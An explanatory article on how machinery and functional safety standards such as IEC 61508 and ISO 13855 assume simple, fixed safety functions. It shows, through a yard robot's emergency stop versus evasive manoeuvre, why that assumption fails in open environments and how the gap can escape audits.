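# When Safety Standards Assume Simple Safety Functions: How the Assumption Fails in Complex Environments and Why It Can Go Unnoticed

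## What is a safety function, and how do standards govern it?

A safety function brings a machine or vehicle into a safe state, or keeps it there, with respect to a particular hazard. A common example is the light barrier on a metal press. When a hand breaks the beam of light across the press opening, the control system cuts the power and the press stops. The same reaction is sufficient every time. A mobile robot in a warehouse can also protect people by stopping when somebody gets close. If it instead steers around the person and keeps working, the safe response depends on where the person is heading and what else is in the way.

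Engineers design and check safety functions according to technical standards, many of them from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). In *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, Adler and Klaes (2022), of the German software engineering institute Fraunhofer IESE, argued that these standards rest on a fundamental assumption that safety functions are rather simple and do not adapt closely to the situation in a complex environment. The robot that steers does not fit this assumption. They added that an auditor can check every document a standard requires and still have trouble finding the resulting gap, because the reasoning that connects those documents to a safe product is not written down.

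The paper came out of ExamAI, a German project on testing and auditing AI that focused on smart manufacturing. The relevant law was the EU's Machinery Directive, under which a software fault in a control system must not lead to a hazardous situation. The people who wrote the supporting standards had conventionally programmed software in mind. Adler and Klaes brought the problem and their proposed remedy to a workshop with experts from industry, the statutory accident insurers, and work safety and standardisation bodies. Their remark about simple safety functions is a small part of a longer argument for changing how auditors assess AI and autonomous machines. They reached it by reasoning about what the standards contain and did not report a certified product in which an auditor had overlooked such a gap.

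### The three-step method

For machinery, the starting point is ISO 12100, which lists many types of hazard and gives a three-step method for dealing with them. The first step is inherently safe design, in which the designer removes the hazard or limits the harm it can do, for instance by rounding sharp edges or choosing a weaker motor so that a moving arm cannot hit anyone hard. The second step is technical protection against the remaining hazards, such as the light barrier. In the third step, the manufacturer tells users about the intended use and the residual risk, for example on warning signs.

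The order is binding. Designers should rely on a sensor only when they cannot remove the hazard, and on a sign only when they can do neither. A sharp edge that has been removed cannot cut anyone, whereas a sensor can fail and a worker can ignore a sign. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which replaces the Machinery Directive, requires manufacturers to apply the same three principles "in the order given".

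When electronics or software carry out the protection in the second step, functional safety standards also apply. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly. In its introductory guide, the IEC (2004) gives the example of an electric motor that might overheat. Using a temperature sensor to switch the motor off in time is functional safety. Insulation that withstands the heat protects against the same hazard, but it is not functional safety because it does not have to react.

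IEC 61508 is the main functional safety standard. It applies across industries, and committees in several sectors have based their own standards on it. Its definition of a safety function, as quoted by Ladkin (2008) in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, refers to achieving or maintaining "a safe state" in respect of a specific hazardous event. Ladkin points out that an airbag fits this wording badly, because it reduces injuries but leaves the car as wrecked as it would have been without one. He suggests treating the airbag as an honorary safety function. The definition in the EU Regulation is wider. It covers any function that serves a protective measure against a risk and whose failure could increase that risk, and it doesn't mention a state. The difference matters for functions that protect people without stopping anything.

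Adding a safety function also creates new ways for things to go wrong, so the designer has to consider how each one could malfunction. The most obvious malfunction is failing to act when needed. Adler and Klaes note that acting at the wrong moment can be dangerous too, as when a machine shuts down when it should keep running. Functions that were not introduced for safety can also cause harm when they malfunction. The greater the risk from a malfunction, the more the manufacturer has to do to prevent it, and standards grade that effort using integrity levels.

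### From risk to an integrity level

The IEC guide gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. Workers lift the cover to clean the blade, so lifting it has to stop the blade. A hazard analysis determines what the safety function must do. Once someone has lifted the cover by 5 mm, the motor must lose power and the brake must stop the blade within one second. A risk assessment then determines how dependable the function must be, based on how bad the injury could be (from a bruise to the loss of a hand) and how often people lift the cover (from many times a day to less than once a month). In the example, the function must meet safety integrity level 2 (SIL 2), on a scale from 1 to 4 where 4 is the strictest, and the whole specification fits into two sentences.

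Engineers can get from the risk to the level with a table of such parameters or by calculation. The calculation compares two risks for each hazardous event, the one that exists without the safety function and the one that society will tolerate, and the safety function has to close the gap between them. Suppose that a machine would injure someone once every two years if it had no protection, and that one injury in a thousand years is tolerable. The function may then fail on at most one in 500 of the occasions on which it has to act:

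(1/1000 per year) ÷ (1/2 per year) = 0.002

Engineers call such an occasion a demand. A probability of failure of 0.002 per demand falls within SIL 2. IEC 61508 sets per-demand bands for functions that have to act about once a year or less. For functions that act more often or all the time, such as a light barrier that operators interrupt throughout a shift, it sets the bands in dangerous failures per hour.

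| Level | Probability of dangerous failure on demand | Probability of dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A higher level is not always better. Ladkin gives the example of the dead man's handle on British trains, which applies the emergency brakes if the driver lets go. Drivers collapse at the controls less than once a year across the whole system, so a SIL 4 device would fail to stop a train about once in 10,000 years. He considers that needlessly strict and thinks SIL 2 or SIL 3 would be enough.

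Two other scales recur in machinery and in cars:

- **Performance level (PL):** ISO 13849, the standard for machine control systems, has five levels from a to e, each tied to a band of dangerous failures per hour.
- **Automotive safety integrity level (ASIL):** ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, has four levels from A to D, which engineers assign from the severity of the harm, how often the situation arises and how well the driver could control it.

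The level assigned to a safety function determines how reliable the hardware must be and how rigorously the manufacturer must develop the system. If one control system carries out several safety functions with different levels, the requirements for the highest level apply to the entire system, unless the functions are sufficiently independent. Designers therefore have a strong reason to keep a safety function with a high level separate from the rest of the system.

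### Random faults and systematic faults

The probabilities in the table apply to random hardware faults, which arise when a part degrades, for example when a relay contact welds shut or the lamp in a sensor fails. Manufacturers can count failures over thousands of relays and publish a rate, even though nobody can predict when a particular relay will fail. Engineers can then combine the rates for the sensor, controller and brake into a figure for the whole function. If that figure is too high, they can add a second channel, since two relays seldom fail at the same time.

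A systematic fault comes from a wrong requirement or a design mistake, so it is present from the start in every copy of the product. It causes a failure whenever certain conditions occur together. Adding a second, identical channel does not help, because that channel contains the same mistake.

In an accident that Ladkin describes, an Airbus A320 landed at high speed on a soaked runway at Warsaw airport in September 1993, just after a thunderstorm. The wing spoilers and reverse thrust, which both help to slow an aircraft on the ground, did not come on for about 9 seconds, and the wheel brakes took 13. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and two people died. To keep the spoilers and reverse thrust from operating in flight, the control logic released them only under certain conditions, including weight on the landing gear. The logic could therefore leave the aircraft without them when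 it needed them, even if no component failed.

Software does not wear out, so functional safety standards treat all software faults as systematic. One could still try to measure how often a program fails, but Ladkin cites two 1993 papers, by Littlewood and Strigini and by Butler and Finelli, according to which testing cannot feasibly establish a failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour. All the hourly bands in the table lie below that. A single machine needs more than eleven years to run for 100,000 hours, and even a failure-free run of that length would not show that the rate is below 10⁻⁵ per hour. Running many copies at once shortens the time needed. Ladkin estimates that 4,000 chips would accumulate around ten million hours in three months, but he assumes that their inputs span the whole range of expected operation. That is much easier to arrange for a chip with a few known inputs than for a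 robot in a busy yard.

IEC 61508 therefore deals with software by guiding how people develop it. For each step, from the specification to the final tests, its tables list techniques and rate them for each SIL, for example as "recommended" or "highly recommended". Developers have some freedom to combine techniques, and an auditor can check which ones they used.

Using these techniques may not deliver the reliability that the levels suggest. Ladkin objects that nobody has shown a link between a specific technique and a specific level of software quality, let alone for the full set of techniques and all four levels. By his figures, typical safety-critical code has about one error per 1,000 lines, and the best developers achieve one per 25,000. He sees a wide gap between these error rates and what SIL 3 requires, since any single error might be dangerous. Adler and Klaes made a similar point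 in 2022, that the standards contain no measure of how effective the software techniques have to be. A claim that software meets SIL 3 is therefore about how carefully people built it, and need not rest on a measured failure rate.

IEC 61508 covers more than broken parts and coding errors. The IEC guide lists incorrect specifications and missing safety requirements among the causes of dangerous failure that the standard addresses. But a missing requirement is much harder to look for than a worn relay, because somebody first has to think of the situation in which the requirement would matter.

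The IEC guide and Ladkin's chapter both describe the first edition of IEC 61508. The current edition is the second, published in 2010, and the third is due in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page. The tables will probably remain in the third edition, because a catalogue entry for the draft software part, Genorma's *IEC 61508-3 ED3*, still refers to them.

### How a standard gains legal weight

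Manufacturers are generally free to ignore a standard, but in the EU, following a harmonised standard has a legal effect. EU machinery law contains essential health and safety requirements, which are mandatory but broad. For example, the new EU Regulation requires that errors in the logic of a control system must not lead to hazardous situations, but this gives designers very little guidance on how to prevent them. The European Commission asks the European standardisation organisations to write harmonised standards that fill in the detail. One of these is EN ISO 12100, the European version of the standard with the three steps.

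Once the Commission has published the reference of a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a product conforming to the standard meets the essential requirements the standard covers. This presumption of conformity does not extend to other requirements. Where it applies, the manufacturer does not have to argue separately that the standard was good enough. The new Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Until then, manufacturers work under the Machinery Directive, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2023/1586* (2023) deals with the harmonised standards for that Directive.

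The presumption can spare a manufacturer from having to involve an outside assessor. Devices that detect the presence of people, such as light barriers, are on a list of products with special assessment rules. A manufacturer may assess such a device itself if it has followed harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise it must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to carry out such assessments. The Regulation does not cover most road vehicles, which authorities approve under separate EU law, so following ISO 26262 does not give a manufacturer this presumption.

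### The safety case

A manufacturer can also argue directly that a product is safe by using a safety case, or safety assurance case, which is a reviewable argument, with evidence and stated assumptions, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. In an article for KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, the two Fraunhofer researchers give an example. The top claim is that the product is safe. This requires, among other things, control of the electrical hazard, which requires an undamaged power cable, which requires adequate insulation. The developers must then show that the insulation is adequate with evidence such as a test result. Some steps hold only under an assumption, such as that the user is experienced or that the current stays below a certain value, and the developers write the assumption next to the step that needs it. In 2022 Adler and Klaes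 found that safety cases were well established in the nuclear, railway and medical industries and already heavily used by carmakers, but that practitioners and standards committees had almost completely neglected them in mining, agriculture and manufacturing, the fields in which the Machinery Directive applies.

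## Where do the standards assume that safety functions are simple?

Adler and Klaes mention the assumption only as an example and quote no clause that contains it. IEC 61508 even seems to conflict with it. The standard's volume of definitions, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), refers to applications "covering a wide range of complexity" and describes the framework as robust enough for future developments. Readers therefore have to infer the assumption from particular provisions, and some of these inferences are stronger than others.

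### Complex equipment and complex behaviour

A safety function can be complex because the equipment that carries it out is complicated, or because the behaviour it has to produce is. The main concern behind IEC 61508 was the equipment. During the 1980s, manufacturers increasingly used computers instead of hardwired circuits to carry out safety functions. Bell, of Britain's Health and Safety Executive, who chaired the IEC's working group on functional safety, described the consequences in an article on the 1993 draft. Even when a computer implemented "relatively simple safety functions", it was far more complex than the circuit it replaced. Engineers could no longer predict its performance with the confidence they were used to, and testing was necessary but not sufficient.

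To stop the rotating blade under the hinged cover, an engineer can cut the motor's power with either a switch and a few relays or a programmable controller. The controller can fail in many more ways, but the machine has to do the same thing in both cases.

IEC 61508 calls a system low-complexity if the failure modes of every component are well defined and engineers can completely determine how the system behaves when something is faulty. Omron's *What Is A Low Complexity E/E/PE Safety-Related System?* reproduces the IEC's own example, in which limit switches cut the power to an electric motor through contactors (heavy-duty relays). The manufacturer may skip some of the standard's requirements if dependable field experience gives enough confidence in the system and the manufacturer justifies each omission. The standard doesn't list which requirements. The IEC text in Omron's *How Does IEC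 61508 Apply To Low Complexity E/E/PE Safety-Related Systems?* calls the conditions "very restrictive". *Unpacking IEC 61508*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, explains that if engineers already know every failure mode and its effect, the development process probably matters little.

A similar distinction applies to the individual elements of a safety system, such as the sensor, programmable controller and final element in exida's *IEC 61508 2010 Definitions Regarding Minimum Hardware Fault Tolerance*. An element is Type A if it meets the conditions for low complexity and there is dependable data on how often it fails. All other elements are Type B, and Bell gives programmable electronic components as the example.

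The type determines how much protection against hardware faults the designer must build in. Designers can provide it through redundancy, which the standard measures as hardware fault tolerance. They can also raise the safe failure fraction, which is roughly the share of failures that lead to the safe state or get caught by the system's self-checks. According to Analog Devices, a Type A element with enough redundancy can reach SIL 1, 2 or even 3 with a safe failure fraction of zero. A Type B element needs better self-checks, more redundancy, or both. The committee introduced these rules because engineers had little confidence in predicted failure rates.

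Both classifications are about faults inside the equipment. Neither takes account of how hard it is to decide on the right response:

| Safety function | Equipment | Response | Class in IEC 61508 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A switch on a cover cuts the motor's power through contactors | Simple | The same every time | Low complexity; Type A if failure data are dependable |
| A programmable controller cuts the motor's power when the cover opens | Complex | The same every time | Type B |
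| A programmable controller steers a robot around people | Complex | Depends on the situation | Type B |

A controller that stops a motor and a controller that steers a robot are both classed as Type B elements. Adler and Klaes are concerned with how their behaviour differs. Stricter requirements for Type B elements help when a processor fails, but not when two working processors compute the same path and it leads into a cyclist.

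The IEC uses "complex" in the same sense when it limits how low a failure rate anyone may claim for a single safety system. The lowest rate allowed is one dangerous failure in 100,000 demands or in a billion hours. The IEC describes these limits as what is currently achievable for relatively complex systems, such as programmable electronics.

IEC 61508 thus deals with complex equipment at length but has no corresponding class for complex behaviour. Whether its provisions work for complex behaviour depends on four premises. These are interpretations of the standard, and each has exceptions.

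### A safe state exists and is known in advance

IEC 61508 defines a safety function as one that achieves or maintains a safe state. In Bell's example of a typical protection system, a sensor detects that a machine is running too fast or that a chemical plant is too hot. The electronics then cut the power to the motor or open a valve to relieve the pressure. The designer has chosen the safe state in advance.

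The premise also affects how engineers count failures. The safe failure fraction gives a design credit for failing towards the safe state, so engineers can only calculate it if they know which state that is. The same applies to spurious trips, which are unnecessary shutdowns. With two channels, a designer can let either one shut the machine down or require both to agree. For SIL 2, Bell's table from the draft standard gives 0.8 to 1.4 years between spurious trips for the basic designs in which one channel is enough, and 1,281 years for a design in which both must agree. He says that one often has to accept more frequent trips for the sake of safety.

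This makes sense for a press, where an unnecessary stop reduces production, but a car that stops for no reason on a motorway is itself a hazard. The trade-off Bell describes works only if stopping is harmless, though he does not state this assumption.

The standard's wording allows more than these examples suggest. The IEC notes that IEC 61508 does not explicitly use the concept of "fail safe", although designers may adopt it. The definition of a safe state does not limit it to standstill either. A designer could define a mobile robot's safe state as being more than a metre from the nearest person. But the robot cannot just enter that state and stay there, because people move too. Ladkin objects more generally that safety also depends on behaviour, which sorting states into safe and unsafe does not capture.

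### Protection is separate from ordinary control

IEC 61508 distinguishes between the machine, the control system that runs it, and the safety-related systems that protect people from it. When engineers work out an integrity level, they take the risk without the safety function to be the risk from the machine and its control system alone. Fowler (2022), in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*, stresses that the initial hazard analysis must concern the machine and its control system, and that the safety functions come later. This is easy for a press, because one can imagine it without the light barrier and estimate how often it would crush a hand.

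Estimating the risk without the safety function is much harder for a robot whose route planner also keeps it away from people. Without the planner, the robot would not go anywhere, so there is no unprotected version to assess. An engineer could invent one, such as a robot that plans its routes as if the yard were empty, but the estimate would depend heavily on how the engineer imagined it.

Under IEC 61508, protection is normally separate from control, but it does not have to be. Ladkin notes that the control system may itself be safety-related. According to Fowler, the control system must also meet the standard's requirements if the manufacturer claims that a control function fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours. The standard also covers safety functions that operate continuously, where a fault can cause danger almost at once. In cars, ISO 26262 extends to functions that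 were not introduced for safety, such as steering. A manufacturer may therefore combine protection and control, but must then develop much more of the machine to the strict rules, including its most complicated software.

### The right response can be specified in full

IEC 61508 defines safety integrity as the probability that a system satisfactorily performs the specified safety functions under all the stated conditions. Someone has to write down the functions and conditions before that probability can be assessed. Two sentences were enough for the blade under the cover. The specification "avoid people" is shorter, but a tester could not use it to decide whether a particular swerve was correct.

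Fowler's example of pedestrians crossing a busy road shows how a short requirement can work even in complicated surroundings. He lists many things the engineers would need to know, including the types of vehicle, the weather, nearby schools, and pedestrians' tendency to take risks. But his requirement for the safety function is a single sentence: pedestrians and moving traffic must be safely separated in time or space. Engineers could meet it with a pedestrian crossing, a footbridge, an underpass or a bypass, none of which requires a machine to judge where a particular pedestrian is heading. The requirement can stay short because the designer is free to choose a solution that avoids this judgement, a freedom that a manufacturer gives up when it chooses to have its robot work among people.

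The standard also has engineers consider one hazardous event at a time. Fowler cites a note saying that each event needs its own overall safety function, and Ladkin quotes the clause that requires a separate risk estimate for each. Ladkin objects that reducing one risk can increase another. His example is an experimental jet fuel that was less likely to ignite in a crash but would have needed new equipment to deliver it to the engines, which might have made engine trouble in flight more likely. He found no guidance in IEC 61508 on how to weigh the two risks.

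Such conflicts are rare with an emergency stop on a press. But a robot that swerves to avoid one person may get closer to another, so the conflict can arise whenever the safety function acts. This extends Ladkin's argument to a case he did not discuss.

### Danger comes from malfunction

Integrity levels limit how often a safety function may fail dangerously, but under IEC 61508 a function that never fails is not necessarily safe. Bell counts specification errors as systematic faults, along with incorrect or incomplete sensor inputs. He also mentions the view that most mistakes in software-based systems are in the specification, so writing the software twice in different languages may not help. A robot that correctly follows a specification that leaves out cyclists has a systematic fault by Bell's definition.

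Fowler shows why counting failures is not enough. He breaks down the risk reduction that a safety function achieves as follows:

actual reduction = maximum reduction − loss from failures to act − new risk from wrong actions

The maximum reduction is what the function would achieve if it never failed. It depends only on what the function does and how well it does it. Take the earlier machine, with one injury every two years if unprotected and one in a thousand years tolerable. Suppose that its safety function never fails, but that the specified response does not help in one dangerous situation out of a hundred:

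1/2 per year × 1/100 = 1/200 per year

Even if nothing malfunctioned, there would be one injury every 200 years, five times the tolerable rate. More reliable hardware would not change this figure.

Fowler concludes that engineers must first assess the function under failure-free conditions. In earlier work he had found that some rail and air traffic standards concentrated far too much on reliability. He regards this as a departure from the principles of IEC 61508, so on his account the industries that adapted the standard are at fault. IEC 61508 itself supports this premise the least of the four.

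One provision weakens his defence. Although nobody can in general put a probability on systematic failures, the IEC allows a manufacturer that has met all the standard's requirements to claim that a safety function meets its target for dangerous failures. If the hazard analysis missed the cyclists, the specification will probably miss them too, and the manufacturer could make this claim in good faith.

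### A distance calculated in advance

ISO 13855 shows how a standard can protect people without any assessment of the situation. It requires manufacturers to place light curtains (rows of light barriers), laser scanners and similar devices far enough from a hazard that a person who triggers the device cannot reach the hazard before the machine stops. SICK's *From theory to safe implementation* (2025) traces the standard back to EN 999 from 1998. The third edition of ISO 13855 appeared in November 2024.

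For a fixed device, Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the current formula:

S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z

S is the required distance, and K is the person's approach speed, which is 1,600 mm per second for walking and 2,000 mm per second for a reaching arm. T is the time from detection until the machine stops. D_DS allows for how far a person can reach past the device before it responds, for example by putting a hand over or under the beams. Z allows for factors such as measurement errors and weakening brakes.

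Suppose that the sensor and controller take 0.1 seconds to respond, the machine takes another 0.35 seconds to stop, and the engineer adds 0.05 seconds as a tolerance. T is then 0.5 seconds:

1,600 mm/s × 0.5 s = 800 mm

With the speed for a reaching arm, the calculated distance between the light curtain and the hazard is 1,000 mm. Because this is more than 500 mm, the engineer may use the walking speed instead, as long as the final distance is at least 500 mm. The light curtain must then be at least 800 mm from the hazard, plus the two supplements.

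Every value in the formula is fixed before anyone approaches the machine. If the engineer measures the stopping time, they take ten measurements and use the longest. The light curtain does not have to distinguish a worker reaching for the blade from one walking past, because the machine stops for both, even though some of those stops are unnecessary.

In return, an inspector can check the protection by measuring a time and a distance, without predicting what anyone will do, and two inspectors should get nearly the same result. Few rules for a robot that interprets its surroundings could be this easy to check. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024) also describes the speeds as "time tested and proven in practical experience", and CSA Group's *ISO 13855:2010* has the same wording for the previous edition.

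The constants are valid only for the people and movements the committee considered. ISO 13855 does not cover running, jumping or falling, and it applies to people aged 14 and over. Someone running at 3 m per second would cover the 0.8 m in 0.27 seconds and reach the machine while it was still moving. The designer has to confirm that the application is within the standard's assumptions before calculating the distance. An employer can keep children out of a factory and forbid running there, but this is harder to do in an open yard.

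The 2024 edition also goes some way beyond the simple stop. It defines speed and separation control, a safety function that maintains the required distance by changing the machine's speed or trajectory according to where it detects people. For a moving machine, the formula adds a term for the distance the hazard travels after detection. Suppose a vehicle moving at 1 m/s takes 0.1 seconds to respond, then brakes at 2.5 m/s² and stops in another 0.4 seconds. It travels 100 mm before braking and 200 mm while braking, so the distance from the earlier example grows from 800 to 1,100 mm before supplements.

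The standard's vocabulary has also moved away from standstill, replacing "overall system stopping performance" with "overall system response time". This time ends when the machine has achieved the intended risk reduction, which ISO notes can happen while dangerous parts are still moving.

These changes came two years after Adler and Klaes described traditional protective measures as quite simple and not very situation-specific. The changes show that a machinery standard can include a function that responds to where people are. But the function's criterion is still simple, because the machine only has to keep a calculated distance. When a person's direction of approach is unknown, the formula still uses a fixed human speed, so the machine does not have to predict what the person will do.

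### Does the duty to analyse hazards solve the problem?

A defender of the standards could reply that this matters little, because manufacturers must analyse the hazards of every machine, however complex its safety functions. According to Fowler's account of IEC 61508, engineers must determine the hazards under all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including faults, misuse and malicious acts, and pay particular attention to unusual modes of operation. He also emphasises that a system's safety depends on its physical, operating, legal and maintenance environment. If cyclists regularly cross a yard, a competent hazard analysis should include them, and a manufacturer that overlooks them has not applied the standard properly.

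This answers the claim that IEC 61508 ignores the surroundings or excludes complex functions, but it does not show that following the standard is enough. The duty covers what is reasonably foreseeable. For a press with one opening and one operator, an experienced engineer can go through the possibilities and be fairly sure of having covered them. In an open yard, the same engineer can work just as carefully and still have no good way of telling whether the list is complete. The later steps do not make up for this, because their tables of techniques depend on the integrity level and are the same for a stop and an evasive manoeuvre with the same level.

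The timing of the hazard analysis is also a problem, because it comes near the start of the process, before the safety functions exist. Some hazards of a steering robot become apparent only after engineers decide how it will detect people and choose a path. IEC 61508 requires another analysis, and possibly several, if later decisions change the basis of earlier ones. Ladkin considers repeated analyses inevitable when software is involved, because each stage of development reveals hazards that engineers could not have described before. He found no guidance in the standard on how to fit the repeated analyses into its sequence of steps.

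## What changes when a safety function depends on the situation?

A mobile robot is carrying parts across a work yard at 2 m/s when a person steps out from behind a parked lorry a few metres ahead. The manufacturer could have equipped the robot with an emergency stop, which applies the brakes whenever a laser scanner detects something in a fixed zone ahead, or with an evasive manoeuvre, in which the robot steers around the person and keeps working. The evasive manoeuvre is a situation-specific safety function because the correct response depends on what is happening around the robot.

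### One robot, two safety functions

*The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes an autonomous machine as repeating four steps: it senses its surroundings, works out what is there, decides what to do and acts. The emergency stop hardly needs the second and third steps. It works the same way whether the scanner has detected a person or a pallet, and wherever the person is heading, because the engineer allowed for a fixed human speed when calculating the size of the zone. The evasive manoeuvre needs all four steps, and each one depends on the surroundings.

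| | Emergency stop | Evasive manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|
| **What the robot has to do** | | |
| Sense | Whether something is in the zone | Where the person is, how they are moving, what else is nearby and which areas the sensors cannot see |
| Predict | Nothing about this person | Where everyone nearby will be over the next few seconds, including how they react to the robot |
| Decide | Nothing, since it always brakes | Which side to pass on, how fast, and when to give up and brake |
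| **What has to be true of the yard** | | |
| Speed and direction of others | Nobody approaches faster than the speed used for the zone | People keep roughly to the predicted speed and direction |
| Occlusion | Nobody steps out from cover inside the zone | Nobody is hidden in the space the robot steers into |
| Grip | Enough to brake within the calculated distance | Enough to brake and turn at the same time |
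| Kinds of moving object | The scanner can detect them | The sensors can detect them, and they move in the way the prediction expects |
| Where the robot ends up | Standing still there is safe | The new path is safe for everybody, not only for the person it avoids |

The lower half of the table lists context assumptions, which are conditions that the surroundings or the use must meet for a safety function to protect people as intended. An engineer can check most of the emergency stop's context assumptions in advance, for example by measuring the braking distance on a wet surface. But several of the evasive manoeuvre's assumptions concern what people will do in the next few seconds, which an engineer cannot determine by measuring beforehand.

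Even the assumption about grip is more demanding. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, point out that a car's tyres can exert only a limited force on the road, so whatever force the car uses for turning is not available for braking. The same applies to the robot. Suppose that its tyres can provide an acceleration of 2.5 m/s² in any direction and that a sharp turn takes up 2 m/s². The two act at right angles, so this much is left for braking:

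√(2.5² − 2²) = 1.5 m/s²

If the person changes direction while the robot is turning, the robot can at first brake only 60% as hard as it could on a straight path.

Stopping has risks of its own. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) consider a robot that has correctly detected an object in its path in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*. If the robot continues, it hits the object, and if it only slows down, it still hits the object, but less hard. Stopping and waiting may create an obstruction. The only option they mark as safe is changing path to keep a minimum separation. This assumes that the robot succeeds in keeping that separation, which is the difficult part.

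Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, describe a related problem in which a robot can stop before it hits anything, but in a place where an approaching vehicle cannot avoid it. In the yard, this could happen if the robot brakes for the person and stops just around a corner from an oncoming forklift.

### Why designers want situation-specific functions

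The main reason to make a safety function depend on the situation is that a fixed response has to suit the worst case, so the machine behaves as if the worst case were always present. Adler and Klaes give the example of a cobot, a robot arm that works next to people without a fence. A designer can make its gripper permanently slow and weak, as the first step of ISO 12100 would suggest, but the cobot then works slowly even when nobody is in the room. A protective function that limits the speed only when somebody is close avoids most of this loss. Adler and Klaes expect fixed responses to cause unnecessarily low performance or availability in many situations, though they did not measure the size of this effect.

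A calculation for the yard robot gives an idea of the size of the effect. The braking distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration. Suppose that the robot can brake at 2.5 m/s² on dry ground but only at 0.5 m/s² on ice:

- dry ground: 2² ÷ (2 × 2.5) = 0.8 m
- ice: 2² ÷ (2 × 0.5) = 4 m

A single zone for all weather has to allow 4 m for braking. On a dry day the robot would then stop for people who are in no danger, and in a busy yard it might stand still much of the time.

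Koopman and colleagues found the same difficulty with safe following distances for cars. A car needs so much more distance on an icy hill than on flat, dry pavement that they doubt people would want to use one that always kept the longer distance. They propose dividing a vehicle's operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which an automated system is designed to operate, into many small segments, each with its own safe distance. The car can then follow more closely on dry roads. But this adds the assumption that the car can recognise which segment it is in, and if it mistakes ice for a wet road, the distance will be too short.

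### Finding the assumptions and making them hold

Adler and Klaes see two difficulties with situation-specific safety functions. One is identifying all the context assumptions and making sure they hold. These assumptions are often implicit, and they come from sensor limits and from simplifications in the calculations.

Their example of a sensor limit is an infrared camera that detects workers by their body heat. A thick winter jacket might hide most of that heat. The robot could then drive as if the worker were not there, even though the camera was working and the software processed the image correctly. Someone testing the camera in a heated laboratory with people in shirts would not notice the problem.

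Once engineers have found this assumption, they still have to make it hold. Adler and Klaes note that no other component can guarantee it, so the assumption restricts how customers may use the robot, for example through rules about clothing. An employer can enforce such a rule for its own staff, but a visiting lorry driver will probably not know about it. The robot's safety then depends partly on user information, the last and least preferred step of the three-step method.

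The list of assumptions also depends on the design. Poddey, Brade and colleagues (2019), in *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts*, explain that metal structures can matter a great deal for a system that uses radar, whereas heat may not matter unless the system has a sensor that responds to it. If the manufacturer replaces the infrared camera with radar, engineers no longer need the assumption about jackets, but they need new ones about metal racks and containers. They therefore cannot complete the list until they have chosen the sensors, and they have to revise it when they change one.

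Deciding how much detail to include is also hard. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an office robot with lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Its developers might describe the building in terms of walls and doors and still miss that lidar may not detect a translucent door. For a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, Hawkins and colleagues recommend listing children and adults separately. But too much detail makes the analysis unmanageable, because the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten features of a yard with four possible values each give more than a million combinations.

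Assumptions about other people's behaviour are the hardest to secure. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is a set of mathematical rules for keeping automated cars out of collisions. An introduction to the rules, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), states that nobody can ensure future safety without suitable assumptions about how other vehicles behave. The yard robot's manufacturer can buy a better camera if the first one misses people in jackets, but it has no comparable way to make a pedestrian keep walking in a straight line.

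### The open context

A safety function may also act exactly as specified and still cause harm in a situation that nobody foresaw. This can happen in an open context, an environment that engineers cannot describe completely in advance. Poddey and colleagues, who worked at the German supplier Bosch, argue that a complete description is impossible because the environment has an unlimited number of features and possible interactions, and because it keeps changing after the manufacturer releases the product.

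Adler and Klaes use the example of an open work yard with bicyclists. If safety engineers don't know that a certain kind of moving object occurs in the yard, the robot's evasive manoeuvres may be wrong for it. Suppose the software treats everything that moves as a pedestrian with a top speed of 1.6 m/s, and the robot needs 2 seconds to swerve into the next lane and back. A pedestrian can cover at most 3.2 m in that time, so the software accepts a lane in which the nearest moving object is 6 m away. If that object is a bicyclist riding towards the robot at 5 m/s, the bicyclist reaches the robot after 1.2 seconds, while it is still in their lane.

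An engineer might have used the same pedestrian speed to calculate the zone for the emergency stop, and overlooking the bicyclist would be a problem there too. But a robot that brakes at 2.5 m/s² stops after 0.8 seconds without leaving its lane, so the bicyclist has a better chance of steering around it. With the evasive manoeuvre, the safety function itself moves the robot into the bicyclist's path.

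Manufacturers can limit the problem by stating where people may use the robot. According to Hawkins and colleagues, a defined operating domain reduces the number of scenarios that engineers have to consider, but in a complex, open environment such as an urban street, too many remain to specify exhaustively. Some scenarios inside the domain therefore go unidentified, and nobody designs protective measures for them. Hawkins and colleagues advise developers to also consider people and things that normally have nothing to do with the robot's task. The bicyclist is an example, because engineers who think about transporting parts between two halls have no reason to think about how the office staff get to work.

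Testing may not reveal the omission. Poddey and colleagues point out that developers usually derive the tests from the same simplified picture of the world as the design. Engineers who forgot bicyclists in the specification will probably forget them in the test plan too, and the robot will pass. Poddey and colleagues call this a misleading argument and consider it worse than having no evidence, because the result appears to support a false claim.

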